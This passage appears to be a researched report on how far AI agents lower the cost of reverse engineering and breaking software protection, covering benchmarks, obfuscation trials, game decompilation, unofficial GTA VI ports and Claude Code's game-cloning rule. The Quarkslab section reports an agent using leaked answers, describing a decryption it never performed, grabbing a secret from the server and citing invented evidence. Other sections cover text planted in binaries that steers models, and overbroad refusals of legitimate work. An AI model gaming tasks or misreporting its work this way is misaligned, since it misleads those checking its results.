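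Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) reported that the campaign would now try to get its demand added to a planned consumer law. The Commission proposed that law on 11 November. The summary in The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) covers loot boxes, virtual currencies and addictive design but mentions no rule on closures, so the campaign will probably need the European Parliament or the member states to add one.

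Governments elsewhere have done no more. Britain said in 2025 that it had no plans to change its law. A Californian bill would have required publishers to offer an offline mode or allow community servers, with exceptions for security and legal obstacles. Rodriguez-Amat writes that a state Senate committee passed it on 29 June, but Holt (2026), in *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*, reported the next day that it had failed and that the campaign was considering a federal bill. A bill proposed in the US Congress in October, the Power to the Players Act, would have the FTC write rules so that buying a game means owning it, according to TechSpot's *New proposed bill would make video games something you own, not rent* (2026).

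## Tests of AI agents on protected programs

The history of consoles, copy protection and cheats includes few measurements of how far AI lowers C, the cost of developing a break. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested this directly. They gave agents programs without source code and tasks with known answers, then recorded how many tasks the agents got right, how long the agents took and often how much the work cost. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than an average English word.

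### Small programs without protection

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on two small programs, a server with its own encrypted message format and a file manager with a security flaw. In an earlier study, 48 people had analysed both programs and were scored on each, with one point for each of seven things they understood. The 2026 study gave nine AI models the same programs, ran each model five times on each program, and used the same scoring. Another model marked the answers, and in a sample of 200 its marks agreed with those of human experts 94.5% of the time.

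The ten people who earned the most points for the time they took averaged 6.7 on the server and 5.5 on the file manager. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 all scored between 6.6 and 6.8 on the server and between 6.0 and 6.2 on the file manager. The results statistically ruled out any of the three models being more than one point worse than those ten people. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager.

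Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and its maker cannot block particular uses. It needs data-centre hardware, though, and the smaller open-weight models did badly. Some of their runs scored zero, usually because the agent hardly looked at the program before writing a confident report about it. Gemma 4, which runs on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on the server when it had to fetch the code piece by piece. When it received all the decompiled code at once, it scored about 7, as high as the best people, but it did not reach human level on the other program. Small models may therefore do badly partly because of how they handle tools, which better software could correct.

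Neither program had commercial protection, so the results apply to ordinary software and not to a game with Denuvo. The source code was also public before some of the models finished training, so it may have been in their training data.

Program size also limits AI agents. More than three quarters of the functions people opened were ones they had opened before, compared with under a tenth for the three strong models, which relied on holding everything in the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Doria and colleagues therefore decompiled 4,000 real programs to see how many would fit into a window of a million tokens. They found that 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications were too big. The share is probably higher among protected applications, because the researchers left out programs wrapped in packing software, which commercial protection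 often uses, and because obfuscation makes code longer. Newer agents may cope better. OpenAI's announcement of its autumn model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a feature for keeping notes and searching earlier text when the window fills up.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models, none newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 88 small programs from hacking contests. Opus 4.7 solved the most, 62%, at an average of $2.11 per solution. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.4 solved fewer puzzles than the original GPT-5. Some of the successes came from memory, because the models could answer some of the easier puzzles from the description alone.

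Benkraouda and colleagues also raised the budget or told the agent to persist, but only 10 to 15% of the failed attempts then succeeded. Most of the failures occurred where the agent had to understand what the code did. Of the successful attempts, 70% finished within two minutes and 85% within five, while failed attempts ran six to eight times as long as successful ones. An attacker with a long list of small programs could therefore give up on each one after five minutes and keep most of the successes. This would work well for finding weak products among many, but much less well for breaking one particular game.

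*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested eight AI models on programs that check a secret input with one of 48 ciphers. Each cipher had nine versions, for a total of 432 tasks, which varied in how the program stored its key and how readable the compiled code was. GPT-5.4, the best model, recovered the secret in 59% of the tasks within three attempts and scored 64 out of 100 overall. A team of three experts scored 92, but they worked only on the 48 hardest versions and had one attempt at each, so the gap would probably have been wider under equal conditions.

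Limits on the agents partly offset this, since each attempt could use at most 30 steps and 600,000 tokens. The software around the model also affected scores. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 48 with the researchers' own agent software and 63 with OpenAI's Codex. Chen and colleagues did not test professional obfuscation.

### Larger programs, with and without protection

Scores on small or familiar programs can overstate how well agents handle real software. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three file compressors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved every version of a compressor of about 1,100 lines for $0.90 each. It also solved every version of a well-known public compressor in which the researchers had changed only about 200 lines, for about $2. A private compressor, roughly fifteen times as long as the small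 one, cost $31 and took 95 minutes per version, and the model fully solved seven of the eight versions.

For the SRE-Bench benchmark, experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs that no model could have seen in training. The programs average 16,900 lines and include games, file formats, network software, device firmware and imitation malware. The researchers compiled them into 262 versions, each with six automatically graded tasks, and keep everything private so that future models cannot learn the answers.

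Of the 262 versions, 128 carry deliberate protection. The researchers wrote 44 protection techniques based on ideas from commercial products. The techniques include encrypted code, a simulated processor like Denuvo's, detection of analysis tools and online licence checks. These techniques are the closest published imitation of commercial protection, though the test did not include Denuvo itself.

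In the main test, every model used the same agent software and had up to six hours per program.

| Model | Average score out of 6 | Programs fully solved | Average cost per attempt | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.55 | 82% | $13.50 | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.69 | 31% | $42.50 | 88 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.58 | 27% | $34.70 | 123 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.91 | 12% | $23.60 | 81 minutes |
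| GPT-5.5 | 1.02 | 4% | $17.80 | 46 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.85 | 1% | $0.50 | 61 minutes |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.45 | 1% | $13.50 | 66 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.21 | 0% | $26.60 | 149 minutes |

The averages include only attempts the researchers could grade. For GPT-6 Astra, that was 181 of the 262 versions, because its public safeguards often made it refuse. Dividing the cost by the share of programs solved gives about $135 per full solution for GPT-5.6 Sol and $16 for GPT-6 Astra. This is an eightfold fall between two successive models from one company, but the ratio is approximate because the models were graded on different selections of programs.

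The open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.2 did very poorly on these programs. DeepSeek's model produced only two full solutions, at about $66 each including the cost of its failed attempts, which was half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Kimi K3 was not in this test, and its success on two small programs does not show that it could handle a large protected one.

Spence and colleagues measured the effect of protection alone by comparing otherwise identical builds with and without it. Protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 points to 2.50. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 5.33, almost as high as the best model, to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points. Astra spent 1.5 times as much per point on protected programs as on unprotected ones, GPT-5.6 Sol spent 3.4 times as much, and the weaker models spent between 9 and 35 times as much.

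OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their models without safeguards or spending limits. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the programs in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Spence and colleagues report almost the same figures, and give 82.1% and 98.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's announcement also lists 12.5% for Claude Opus 5, but that figure comes from the public test, which had safeguards and spending limits, so it is not comparable with Astra's 88.0%.

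If luck alone decided each attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of at least one success in four would be

1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ = 96%.

It solved 69% of the programs, and nearly a third were probably beyond it however often it tried. This agrees with what Benkraouda and colleagues found on contest puzzles. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a results page from a company that helped build the benchmark, similarly reports that the most expensive attempts were mostly on protected programs that the agent never solved. Spending more on attempts is therefore a poor substitute for using a better model.

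Four attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. Spence and colleagues call identifying the right one an open problem, because an analyst does not have the answers that their hidden marking program uses. A cracker can usually start the game and see whether it runs, so the 99% figure is more relevant to copy protection than to a security audit, where the answer is hard to check.

*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, April 2026) named obfuscation and token limits as the two main obstacles for agents that read code without running it. That fitted the models of the time, but GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that obfuscation is now much less of an obstacle, at least for programs of this size.

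### Obfuscation against AI

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes a week of experiments in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The engineers compiled a tiny password-checking program with different settings of Tigress, an academic obfuscator. The agent could read the code but not run it. Elastic sells software that detects attacks and wants to analyse malware cheaply, so it has less reason than most to exaggerate the strength of obfuscation.

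The agent solved the unprotected version in two minutes for $0.43. Including that version, it solved 8 of the 20 tests that finished properly. Successes cost an average of $2.39 and failures $4.83, so the total cost per solution, including failures, was nearly $10. The agent solved none of the versions with the heaviest combinations of protections. When the engineers raised the settings on six versions it had already solved, it solved all six again, at up to 4.5 times the cost.

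Elastic's engineers then had Claude write new protections, tested each draft on another copy of the model and improved whatever had failed. They developed three this way, and the final version of each stopped the agent. One of the protected programs ran in about 55 milliseconds, but the agent's failed attempts to analyse it cost up to $9.67. Elastic expected this advantage to shrink once agents could run programs as well as read them. The engineers wrote that a skilled person would defeat one of the other designs in under five minutes, so obfuscation aimed at AI may fail against human attackers.

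*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code* (2026) reports a much larger test, with more than two million obfuscated versions of about 2,100 short programs. The researchers asked models to restore readable code and measured how much of the original meaning was preserved. Under the heaviest obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering, preserved 63%, compared with 58% and 55% for two models specially trained on compiled code. The paper appeared in April 2026, but its best-known models, GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025. Its most lasting finding is probably that reasoning mattered more than size or specialist training, since the models that have improved most since then are reasoning models.

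### Tests by companies that sell protection

Three companies that sell software protection have published their own trials. Each has an interest in concluding that good protection still works, and each chose its own target.

Quarkslab, a French security company, started its experiments after a customer claimed early in 2026 that AI had made obfuscation useless. The company hid text in small programs, applied increasingly strong protections and asked Claude Opus 4.6, and later Opus 5, to recover the text. The agent took about 45 minutes on average. Quarkslab never saw it undo a protection, because it always found another way to the text. The company concluded that obfuscation still makes attacks harder.

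Its account of what went wrong is more useful than the timing. In one session, the agent used a list of correct answers that the engineers had left where it could find them, then described a decryption it had never carried out. In a related trial with a phone app, the agent stopped analysing the app and took the secret from the server, which was running on the same machine.

In several sessions the agent also wrongly concluded that a harmless program was spyware, sometimes citing invented evidence. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that text planted in a program could lead models to propose unsafe actions, but simple checks outside the model blocked those proposals. A protection that depends on confusing the agent is therefore probably easy to weaken.

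Some of the agent's scripts only printed the right answer, although they were described as performing a full analysis. Tests that check only the answers can therefore credit agents with work they did not do. This does not matter to an attacker, who can use a secret however the agent obtained it.

Verimatrix, which protects streaming video, first tested a leading AI model against its own product. The model failed to break the protection, even with guidance from the company's engineers. The engineers then built a deliberately weaker scheme and gave the model the material a real attacker would collect, including a description of the known weaknesses. The model refused to help until they explained that they were testing their own system.

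The model used tens of dollars' worth of computing, but it confidently made a wrong assumption early on and needed about 25 corrections before it understood how the scheme worked. The corrections came from two engineers with 35 years' combined experience who already knew the answer. An outside attacker would not know it, so the trial may overstate the model's ability. On the other hand, the company does not name the model or date the test, and results on SRE-Bench varied greatly between models.

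Bear's *AI Vulnerability Detection Neutralized*, from the French technology group Thales, describes a June 2026 test of the company's Sentinel product. Engineers planted ten security flaws in a small program and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to find them. Without protection, the model found eight in just over three minutes and used 342,000 tokens. With protection, it found none in six hours and 43 minutes and recommended stopping, after using 332 million tokens, about 970 times as many.

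Bear does not give the cost in dollars. At OpenAI's price of $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, the two runs would have cost about $3.40 and $3,300. The actual cost was probably lower, because an agent mostly rereads earlier text and providers usually charge less for that.

The test covered one small program with one run in each condition, so it cannot show how often the agent would fail. The failure is believable, since Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also scored close to zero on the protected programs in SRE-Bench. But the test is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which solved most of those programs.

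### What an attack costs in money and time

The published figures come from different models and tasks, so they give orders of magnitude at best.

| Target | Cost of the AI | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected program of up to about 1,000 lines | $0.40 to $3 | 2 to 11 minutes | Leading models of 2026 usually succeed |
| Unprotected program of about 17,000 lines | $31 with GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly $11 with GPT-6 Astra | 95 minutes with GPT-5.6 Sol | Strong models usually succeed |
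| Tiny obfuscated program | $0.50 to $6 for each success | 2 to 45 minutes | Claude Opus 4.6 solved 7 of 19 |
| Protected program of about 17,000 lines | Roughly $16 with GPT-6 Astra | About 20 minutes | GPT-6 Astra usually succeeds, other public models usually fail |
| Small program with a commercial protection product | Up to about $3,300 | Nearly 7 hours | Claude Opus 4.7 failed |
| Whole commercial system | No measurement | No measurement | A few partial results |

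The separate figures for GPT-6 Astra are estimates, based on the assumptions that half of the programs behind its $13.50 average were protected and that protection raised the cost by 50%.

Agents save a lot of money on small unprotected programs. If a skilled analyst costs $100 an hour, the time spent by the best people in the comparison by Doria and colleagues was worth about $125 for the server and $78 for the file manager. Agents handled comparable programs for a few dollars at most.

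No controlled test covers a whole commercial product such as an office suite or a blockbuster game, which can have millions of lines. In the compressor tests, a program fifteen times as long cost 35 times as much to analyse with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same pattern held up to a million lines, analysing an entire unprotected program would cost about $7,000. If the cost grew only in proportion to length, it would be about $2,000. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on two programs, and the agent might fail altogether at that size.

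But attackers rarely need to understand a whole product. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a flaw in an up-to-date phone by reverse engineering the relevant system component. Making a crack or a cheat may also require understanding only a small part of the program.

Human help can cost more than the AI. If each of the 25 corrections in Verimatrix's trial took 15 minutes at $100 an hour, they would have cost $625, compared with perhaps $50 for the model. This part of C falls only if better models need fewer corrections.

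### How long a higher cost lasts

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A protection that makes an attack m times as expensive loses that effect after

t = 12 × ln(m) / ln(13) months,

when the attack on the protected program costs what the unprotected one used to cost.

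| Measured increase in cost | Multiplier | Months until the fall in price cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, per point | 1.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench, per point | 3.4 | 6 |
| Largest increase from Elastic's stronger settings | 4.5 | 7 |
| Largest increase for a weak model on SRE-Bench, per point | 35 | 17 |
| Thales's test, in tokens | 970 | 32 |

The figure for Thales needs care, since its agent failed and nobody knows what a success would have cost.

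Epoch AI's estimate covers benchmarks in general, and reverse engineering may not follow it. In one of Epoch's own examples, the cost of reaching a set score on a science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, far faster than the average. The estimate also concerns results that some model can already achieve, so it doesn't apply to tasks that every model fails. The fall also doesn't reduce the cost of human work. In the Verimatrix example, a 13-fold cut in the $50 for computing would lower the total only from $675 to about $629.

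A higher cost may not deter anybody, even while it lasts. In the earlier example, nine small products were each worth $10,000 to an attacker. If a break costs $11 in computing, protection would have to multiply that cost by more than 900 before the attack became unprofitable. A factor of 4.5 would raise it to about $50. An attacker who also pays for expert help starts from a higher cost, so the same factor would add more to it, provided that the protection also creates more work for the expert.

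Game publishers need protection to delay attacks more than to make them expensive. The largest increase in Elastic's tests was from eight minutes to 35, while Denuvo's customers want several weeks. An attacker can also run many agents at once, overnight, which Quarkslab considers the main change that AI brings. Protection can delay an attack by weeks only if the available models cannot break it at all, and it may then fail suddenly when a better model arrives. On 1 September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model on Vals AI's page, and protection lowered its score by nearly half. Protection barely lowered the score of GPT-6 Astra, which came out that autumn.

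Protection companies can use the same models to test a product before release, as Elastic and Verimatrix did, and change the product until the agent fails. That raises the cost of the first attack but does not slow the fall in cost afterwards. If computing costs keep falling at Epoch AI's rate, a company would have to make each year's version 13 times as hard to analyse as the last to keep the computing cost of an attack constant. Some obfuscation also slows the program down, and customers already blame Denuvo for stuttering games.

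## AI decompilation of video games in 2026 and the response

Hobbyists spent much of 2026 using AI to decompile console games, port them to other machines and imitate games that were still on sale. Nobody measured the quality of their work, so the evidence comes mostly from the hobbyists, their critics and the publishers who tried to stop them.

### Matching decompilation

Ordinary decompilation aims to produce code that a person can read. Matching decompilation is stricter because volunteers must write source code that compiles to exactly the program the publisher shipped. Different code can do the same job but compile to different instructions. For example, if the original loop adds up a list from first item to last, a loop that runs from last to first gives the same total but doesn't match. Volunteers have to find the original programmer's choices, often by trial and error, and usually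 need the same old compiler that the studio used.

A match proves that the new code behaves like the original, bugs included, without anyone playing through the game. Matching doesn't restore the names and comments that the compiler discarded, so somebody still has to work out, for example, that a particular number is a character's speed.

Fans of Nintendo's *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* took about two years to match one version of the game, finishing in 2021. Suppose a game has 6,000 easy functions (the small units that make up a program) that take half an hour each, and 2,000 hard ones that take an hour and a half each. Matching them all would take 6,000 hours, or 100 weeks for ten volunteers who each work six hours a week.

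AI agents suit this kind of decompilation unusually well because they can check each attempt by compiling it and comparing the result with the original. An agent can keep rewriting a function all night without supervision. In the tests on protected programs, by contrast, repeated attempts helped only if somebody could tell which one was right.

Before-and-after figures are rare. The programmer Chris Lewis wrote in December 2025 that he had made more progress on the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2* in three weeks of running Claude in a loop than in the previous three months. That is at least four times as fast, but this is one hobbyist's account, and his agent worked on the easiest functions first. In the invented example, an AI that did only the easy functions would cut the work from 100 weeks to 50, so it would have to do the hard ones too to finish a game in days.

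### Why decomp.dev closed

By autumn 2026 AI models could apparently do much of the difficult decompilation work. The website decomp.dev listed decompilation projects and showed how much of each game volunteers had matched. On 15 October its administrator, known as Encounter, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes Encounter's view that models such as GPT-6 Astra were much better than earlier ones at following complex directions and writing natural code. Decompiling a moderately sized game had previously taken several active contributors years.

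Encounter objected mainly to how people used AI, though the headlines blamed AI itself. Volunteers publish unfinished projects so that others can contribute, but people were copying those projects, having an AI "finish" them and releasing the results as their own. Encounter called these copies "hostile forks" (a fork is a copy of a project that its new owner can change separately). Some volunteers avoid AI for legal or ethical reasons, and others use it but don't want unchecked contributions.

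Others took volunteers' work and rushed out poor PC versions. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports how Encounter distinguished decompilation from static recompilation, which translates a game's instructions for a new machine without making them readable. Encounter wrote that anyone with an AI subscription can now produce a basic port by recompilation, but that it doesn't help people add new features. It also teaches them little about how the game works, which many volunteers consider the main reason to decompile a game. The lead developer of a PC port of *Banjo-Kazooie* also called AI-generated ports "a race to the bottom" and distanced himself from an AI-assisted port of its sequel.

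Encounter gave no figures for how many projects had suffered, and the closure of an index doesn't stop the projects it listed. But the explanation fits what is known about why people decompile games. Like the game cracker voices38, they earn little money from it and care about the craft and their standing among other enthusiasts. The site's progress counters rewarded them for every fraction of a percent. Once people could raise the number by spending money on AI, it no longer measured skill or effort. Encounter said it had become impossible to tell which projects were mainly human work.

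### Clones of games and office software

A port normally needs data from the original game, so in principle its users may still have to buy that game. A clone is a new program that imitates the original and competes with it. Koebler reports that small studios regularly lose their designs to AI-written clones whose makers never looked at the original code. GamesRadar+'s *Ahead of GTA 6, Take-Two CEO calls out Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that some developers on Steam cancelled demos or test releases for fear that someone would sell a copy before their own game came out, and that imitations of popular games can quickly flood Steam.

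Small products have become worth copying, as the earlier cost model predicts, but copy protection can do little to stop it. Someone can learn the rules of a simple puzzle game by watching a video of it, and anti-tamper software can't prevent that. A studio can withhold its demo, but an unknown game has few other ways to find customers.

Business software faces the same kind of imitation. Koebler wrote that mostly working AI-written copies of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office appeared within days of each other in mid-October. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told him that software engineers were saying that selling software by subscription was "dying as a business model".

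The reports don't measure lost sales, and there are good reasons to doubt that a copy would soon displace the original. Free office suites have existed for decades, and companies still pay for Microsoft's because they want support, reliable handling of old files and a vendor who is responsible when something fails. A small program with few features and no support contract is probably more exposed. AI may also reduce the cost of maintaining a copy, which has usually been harder than writing the first version.

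### Take-Two before the release of *Grand Theft Auto VI*

Take-Two Interactive owns Rockstar Games, which released *Grand Theft Auto VI* for the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles on 19 November 2026 without announcing a PC release date. Take-Two objected to fan-made versions of its games long before AI made them easy to produce. PC Gamer's *Take-Two has been issuing takedowns for GTA mods* describes the company's notices against reverse-engineered versions of *Grand Theft Auto III* and *Vice City*.

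In early October an unofficial version of the previous game, *Grand Theft Auto V*, became playable in a web browser. The site disappeared within hours, but developers soon turned the browser version into apps for phones and Macs. Van der Sar's *Take-Two Targets Hundreds of GTA V Mobile Ports on GitHub* describes four notices that Take-Two sent to GitHub, the main website for sharing code, just before the new game came out. Take-Two alleged in only one of them that a project had hosted the full game.

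The other projects told users to supply their own game files. Take-Two replied that such disclaimers do not automatically protect developers who knowingly help others to infringe. The argument was fairly strong here because the files came from the unofficial browser version, not from a copy that a player could have bought. A project that accepted files from a purchased disc would be in a better position.

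Strauss Zelnick, Take-Two's chief executive, told investors shortly before the release that his business had been "largely immune to piracy concerns forever" but that AI-written ports would make piracy more of a challenge. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 CEO says "this business has been largely immune to piracy"* reports that he promised stronger technical defences and legal action, and expected the problem to be manageable. He told IGN that the matter was creative, not financial. Landymore (2026), in *Grand Theft Auto VI's Publisher Deeply Concerned About Efforts Reverse Engineer Game*, quotes the IGN interview and gives the game's launch sales as $3.79 billion.

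### What happened after the release

On launch day a hacker or group called Cyberleek claimed to have released the Xbox version's files. Take-Two later confirmed a leak. It wrote in a notice to GitHub that "stolen game files from an Xbox Series build" had spread publicly on 20 November, as quoted in Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026). Take-Two did not explain how anyone had obtained the files, so the leak is not evidence that AI or anyone else had broken the console's hardware protection.

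After the program leaked, programmers used AI tools to translate it. The Xbox uses the same family of processors as a PC, which makes a port easier. A project called Leonida appeared on 21 November. Three days later GitHub disabled it and its forks, 3,007 repositories (project folders) in all. Leonida's chat server, which reportedly had nearly 180,000 members, also disappeared, according to Free Press Journal's *GTA 6 Unofficial PC Version Taken Down*.

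On 1 December Take-Two sent ten more notices against ports of the game and an eleventh against a copy of one of its minigames. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC "commercial release" mentioned by Take-Two* counts more than 7,855 affected repositories, while the Japanese report *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請* (松本, 2026) gives about 6,100. Take-Two said in the notices that outsiders had also distributed the PlayStation 5 version. It mentioned its own "commercial release", which readers took as the first official hint of a PC version.

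Two notices that GitHub published on 3 December covered 242 and 132 repositories. GeekRadar's *GTA VI’s new copyright notices mention a PC release* (2026) points out that such totals count copies, not separate ports. Only 13 notices about ports, in the rounds of 24 November, 1 December and 3 December, covered about 11,200 repositories by the higher count.

The claims in a takedown notice are allegations. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that US law lets copyright owners ask a website to remove material and lets users object if they think there was a mistake. GitHub said it lacked the information to validate Take-Two's claim of circumvention in the 3 December notices and acted on the other copyright claims. Take-Two described the projects as producing a "functioning PC build", yet according to one project, nobody had verified that it could start a full game. Take-Two had reason to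 stress the threat in its notices to GitHub and to play it down to investors.

Modders (people who alter games) and some reporters expected faster progress than followed. On 24 November, Park (2026) wrote in *The race to port GTA 6 to PC, explained* that the game could be on PC within days. On 25 November, Allan (2026) reported claims in *'I stay horrified and impressed by how stupidly fast this is advancing'* that the first chapter was playable at a few frames a second, and that some people expected 30 frames a second, the maximum on consoles, around the following weekend.

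TechSpot's *GTA VI unofficial PC ports are already rendering in-game graphics* concluded on 26 November that the game was not yet playable on PC. The leading port ran at 6 to 20 frames a second on an expensive graphics card and used up to 46 gigabytes of memory, about three times what an ordinary gaming PC has. Mwanza (2026), in *Maybe Not Officially and Not Smoothly, But GTA 6 on PC*, reported on 5 December that one modder had played to the end of the first chapter at 17.4 frames a second on a mid-range card. Other modders had shown several players in one game at up to 30 frames a second. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 multiplayer reportedly running on PC as unofficial ports near completion* distinguished this from Rockstar's own online service.

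All these frame rates come from the modders. The videos make it fairly certain that the game ran on PCs in some form within a week of its release, which is remarkable for a program this large. But by 5 December there was no good evidence that anyone had a version an ordinary player could finish. Claims that the PlayStation version was running on hacked consoles remained unconfirmed, although Take-Two's December notices support the claim that files had leaked.

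The demand also attracted fraud. In *Hobbyists and AI vibe coders have GTA 6 running on Windows PC*, Hunt (2026) warned players about malware. The news site TweakTown exposed a 113-gigabyte download of the supposed game as fake.

The financial harm so far is probably small, as Zelnick said, because few people would choose a slow and unfinished port over a console. The harm could grow if a good port appeared before the official PC version, because Take-Two would lose the protection period before it had released the product. Publishers could respond by releasing PC versions sooner. Rockstar took more than a year to bring each of its previous two big games to PC, and its former technical director Obbe Vermeij expects it to shorten the wait. Tangermann (2026), in *GTA 6 Publisher Furious as Reverse Engineers Get It Running on PC*, expects publishers to lock games down further, which would burden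 paying players.

### Anthropic's rule against recreating games

Three weeks before the game came out, Anthropic had tried to limit what Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, could be used for. In late October users found that it was refusing some work on games. Anthropic had not announced the rule or included it in the product's list of changes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported that, according to Anthropic employee Addy Osmani, the company had added two sentences to the instructions that Claude Code gives the model Claude Opus 5.5 before a user's request. They steered the model away from recreating "someone else's specific game". Osmani said that infringing intellectual property already broke Anthropic's rules and that original games should still work.

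This changes a model's behaviour quickly because it requires no retraining, but the model has to decide what two short sentences cover. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. The owner called the restriction a "blanket category rule" that did not distinguish commissioned work from piracy, and asked Anthropic to let professionals prove who they were. Anthropic's support bot had said there were no exceptions.

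The case was less clear than the complaint suggests. Another user replied that the work was no different from any other unauthorised port unless the clients held the rights to the games. Claude had kept working on the projects after the rule was reportedly introduced, and started refusing only when the owner asked whether the rule applied. It then refused in new sessions too. A commenter suggested that the project's saved notes now contained the refusal, and the owner said they would try clearing the notes.

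Other developers complained that Claude Code had blocked work on anti-cheat code and a security review for their own games. Those refusals came from Anthropic's separate safeguards against hacking and may be unrelated to the rule on copying.

By 5 November Anthropic had changed the instructions so that Claude would respond to a request for a copy by offering to build an original game in the same genre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*. Osmani conceded that the tool had been resisting projects "it should have just built". The change helps people who named a famous game only to describe what they wanted, but it does little for the wargame maker, whose clients want a particular game.

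### What such rules can achieve

Zelnick praised Anthropic's rule and said that AI companies which want protection for their own intellectual property should not "stomp on someone else's". GamesRadar+ found no similar restriction at OpenAI in mid-November. OpenAI's and Google's terms have long forbidden customers to infringe other people's rights, so the difference is mainly in enforcement. Those terms let a company close an account afterwards, while Anthropic's instruction is meant to prevent the work. The safeguards that made GPT-6 Astra refuse many SRE-Bench tasks were designed to stop hacking, not copying, and Encounter still listed it among the models that had made decompilation easy.

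Determined customers also have other options when one company sets a rule. In 松本's report, a developer on one of the *Grand Theft Auto VI* projects said they had reached the weekly limit on the Claude subscription their employer provided. If so, the developer was using Claude for at least some of the work a month after the rule appeared, and reached the usage limit before any refusal stopped them.

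A rule that is easy to get around can reduce cloning substantially, because many of those who clone games put in little effort, but it can only delay a port that people badly want. Suppose a rule stops 90 of the 100 people who want to port a game. The other ten keep working, and everybody gets the port if one of them succeeds. If the rule instead stops 90 of 100 people who each want to sell a clone of a different small game, 90 studios avoid a competitor.

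Open-weight models weaken even that effect, because nobody can add an instruction to a copy that someone else is running. These models did poorly on large protected programs, but matching decompilation divides a game into thousands of small pieces with an automatic check for each, so a weaker model may make up for some of its failures by trying more often, though not on functions it cannot solve at all. Limits at the leading companies will probably delay hard projects by months and easier ones by less.

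Meanwhile, mistaken refusals harm legitimate customers. A verification scheme like the one the wargame maker requested would reduce that harm, although a small company or a hobbyist may find it hard to document a right to adapt an old game.

### What players and archives gain

For most old games, a port takes few or no sales from the publisher, because the games are no longer sold. The Video Game History Foundation, an American charity, found in 2023 that 87% of games released in the United States before 2010 were no longer on sale. Their players depend on ageing consoles or on software that imitates those consoles. Quicker decompilation would let fans preserve games that have too few followers to support a two-year project.

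Decompiled code allows changes that are difficult to make in a finished program, such as higher frame rates, support for wider screens and control with two sticks, according to VGC. Programmers can also add features for disabled players. A PC version of *Ocarina of Time* based on the decompiled code can read text aloud to people with poor sight. Archivists use decompilation to recreate code that its owner may have lost, and speedrunners use it to find glitches.

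In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled in *Top System v Belgium* that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works, subject to the terms of the contract. Much business software is still in use after its maker has closed, and a company that depends on such software could now afford a repair that would once have cost more than replacing it.

The benefits depend on quality. An AI that produces matching code gives archivists an accurate reconstruction, but a rushed recompilation may have new bugs and be unreadable to the next volunteer. If experienced volunteers leave, as Encounter's account suggests some may, fewer people will be able to tell good work from bad. Publishers also sometimes revive games after decades, and they could lose sales to a fan version.

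### Copying what a program does

Copyright protects a program's code but not its function. US law excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation". In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the EU's highest court held that copyright did not cover the functions of SAS's statistics software or the language its users wrote in. World Programming, a British company, had written a substitute by studying a licensed copy, with no access to the source code. In the United States, SAS won about $79 million for fraud and breach of its licence, but an appeals court rejected its copyright claim in 2023. A licence can therefore restrict a competitor in ways that copyright doesn't, but only if the competitor has accepted it.

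Games have more to protect because they contain pictures, characters and music. In *Tetris Holding v Xio Interactive* (2012), Xio had deliberately copied *Tetris* for the iPhone and had taken legal advice on what it could copy. A US court held that anyone could use the rules, but that Xio had infringed by also copying the look of the pieces and the board. Likewise, the maker of an AI-written clone of a Steam game may use the game's idea, but not its artwork or a close imitation of how it looks.

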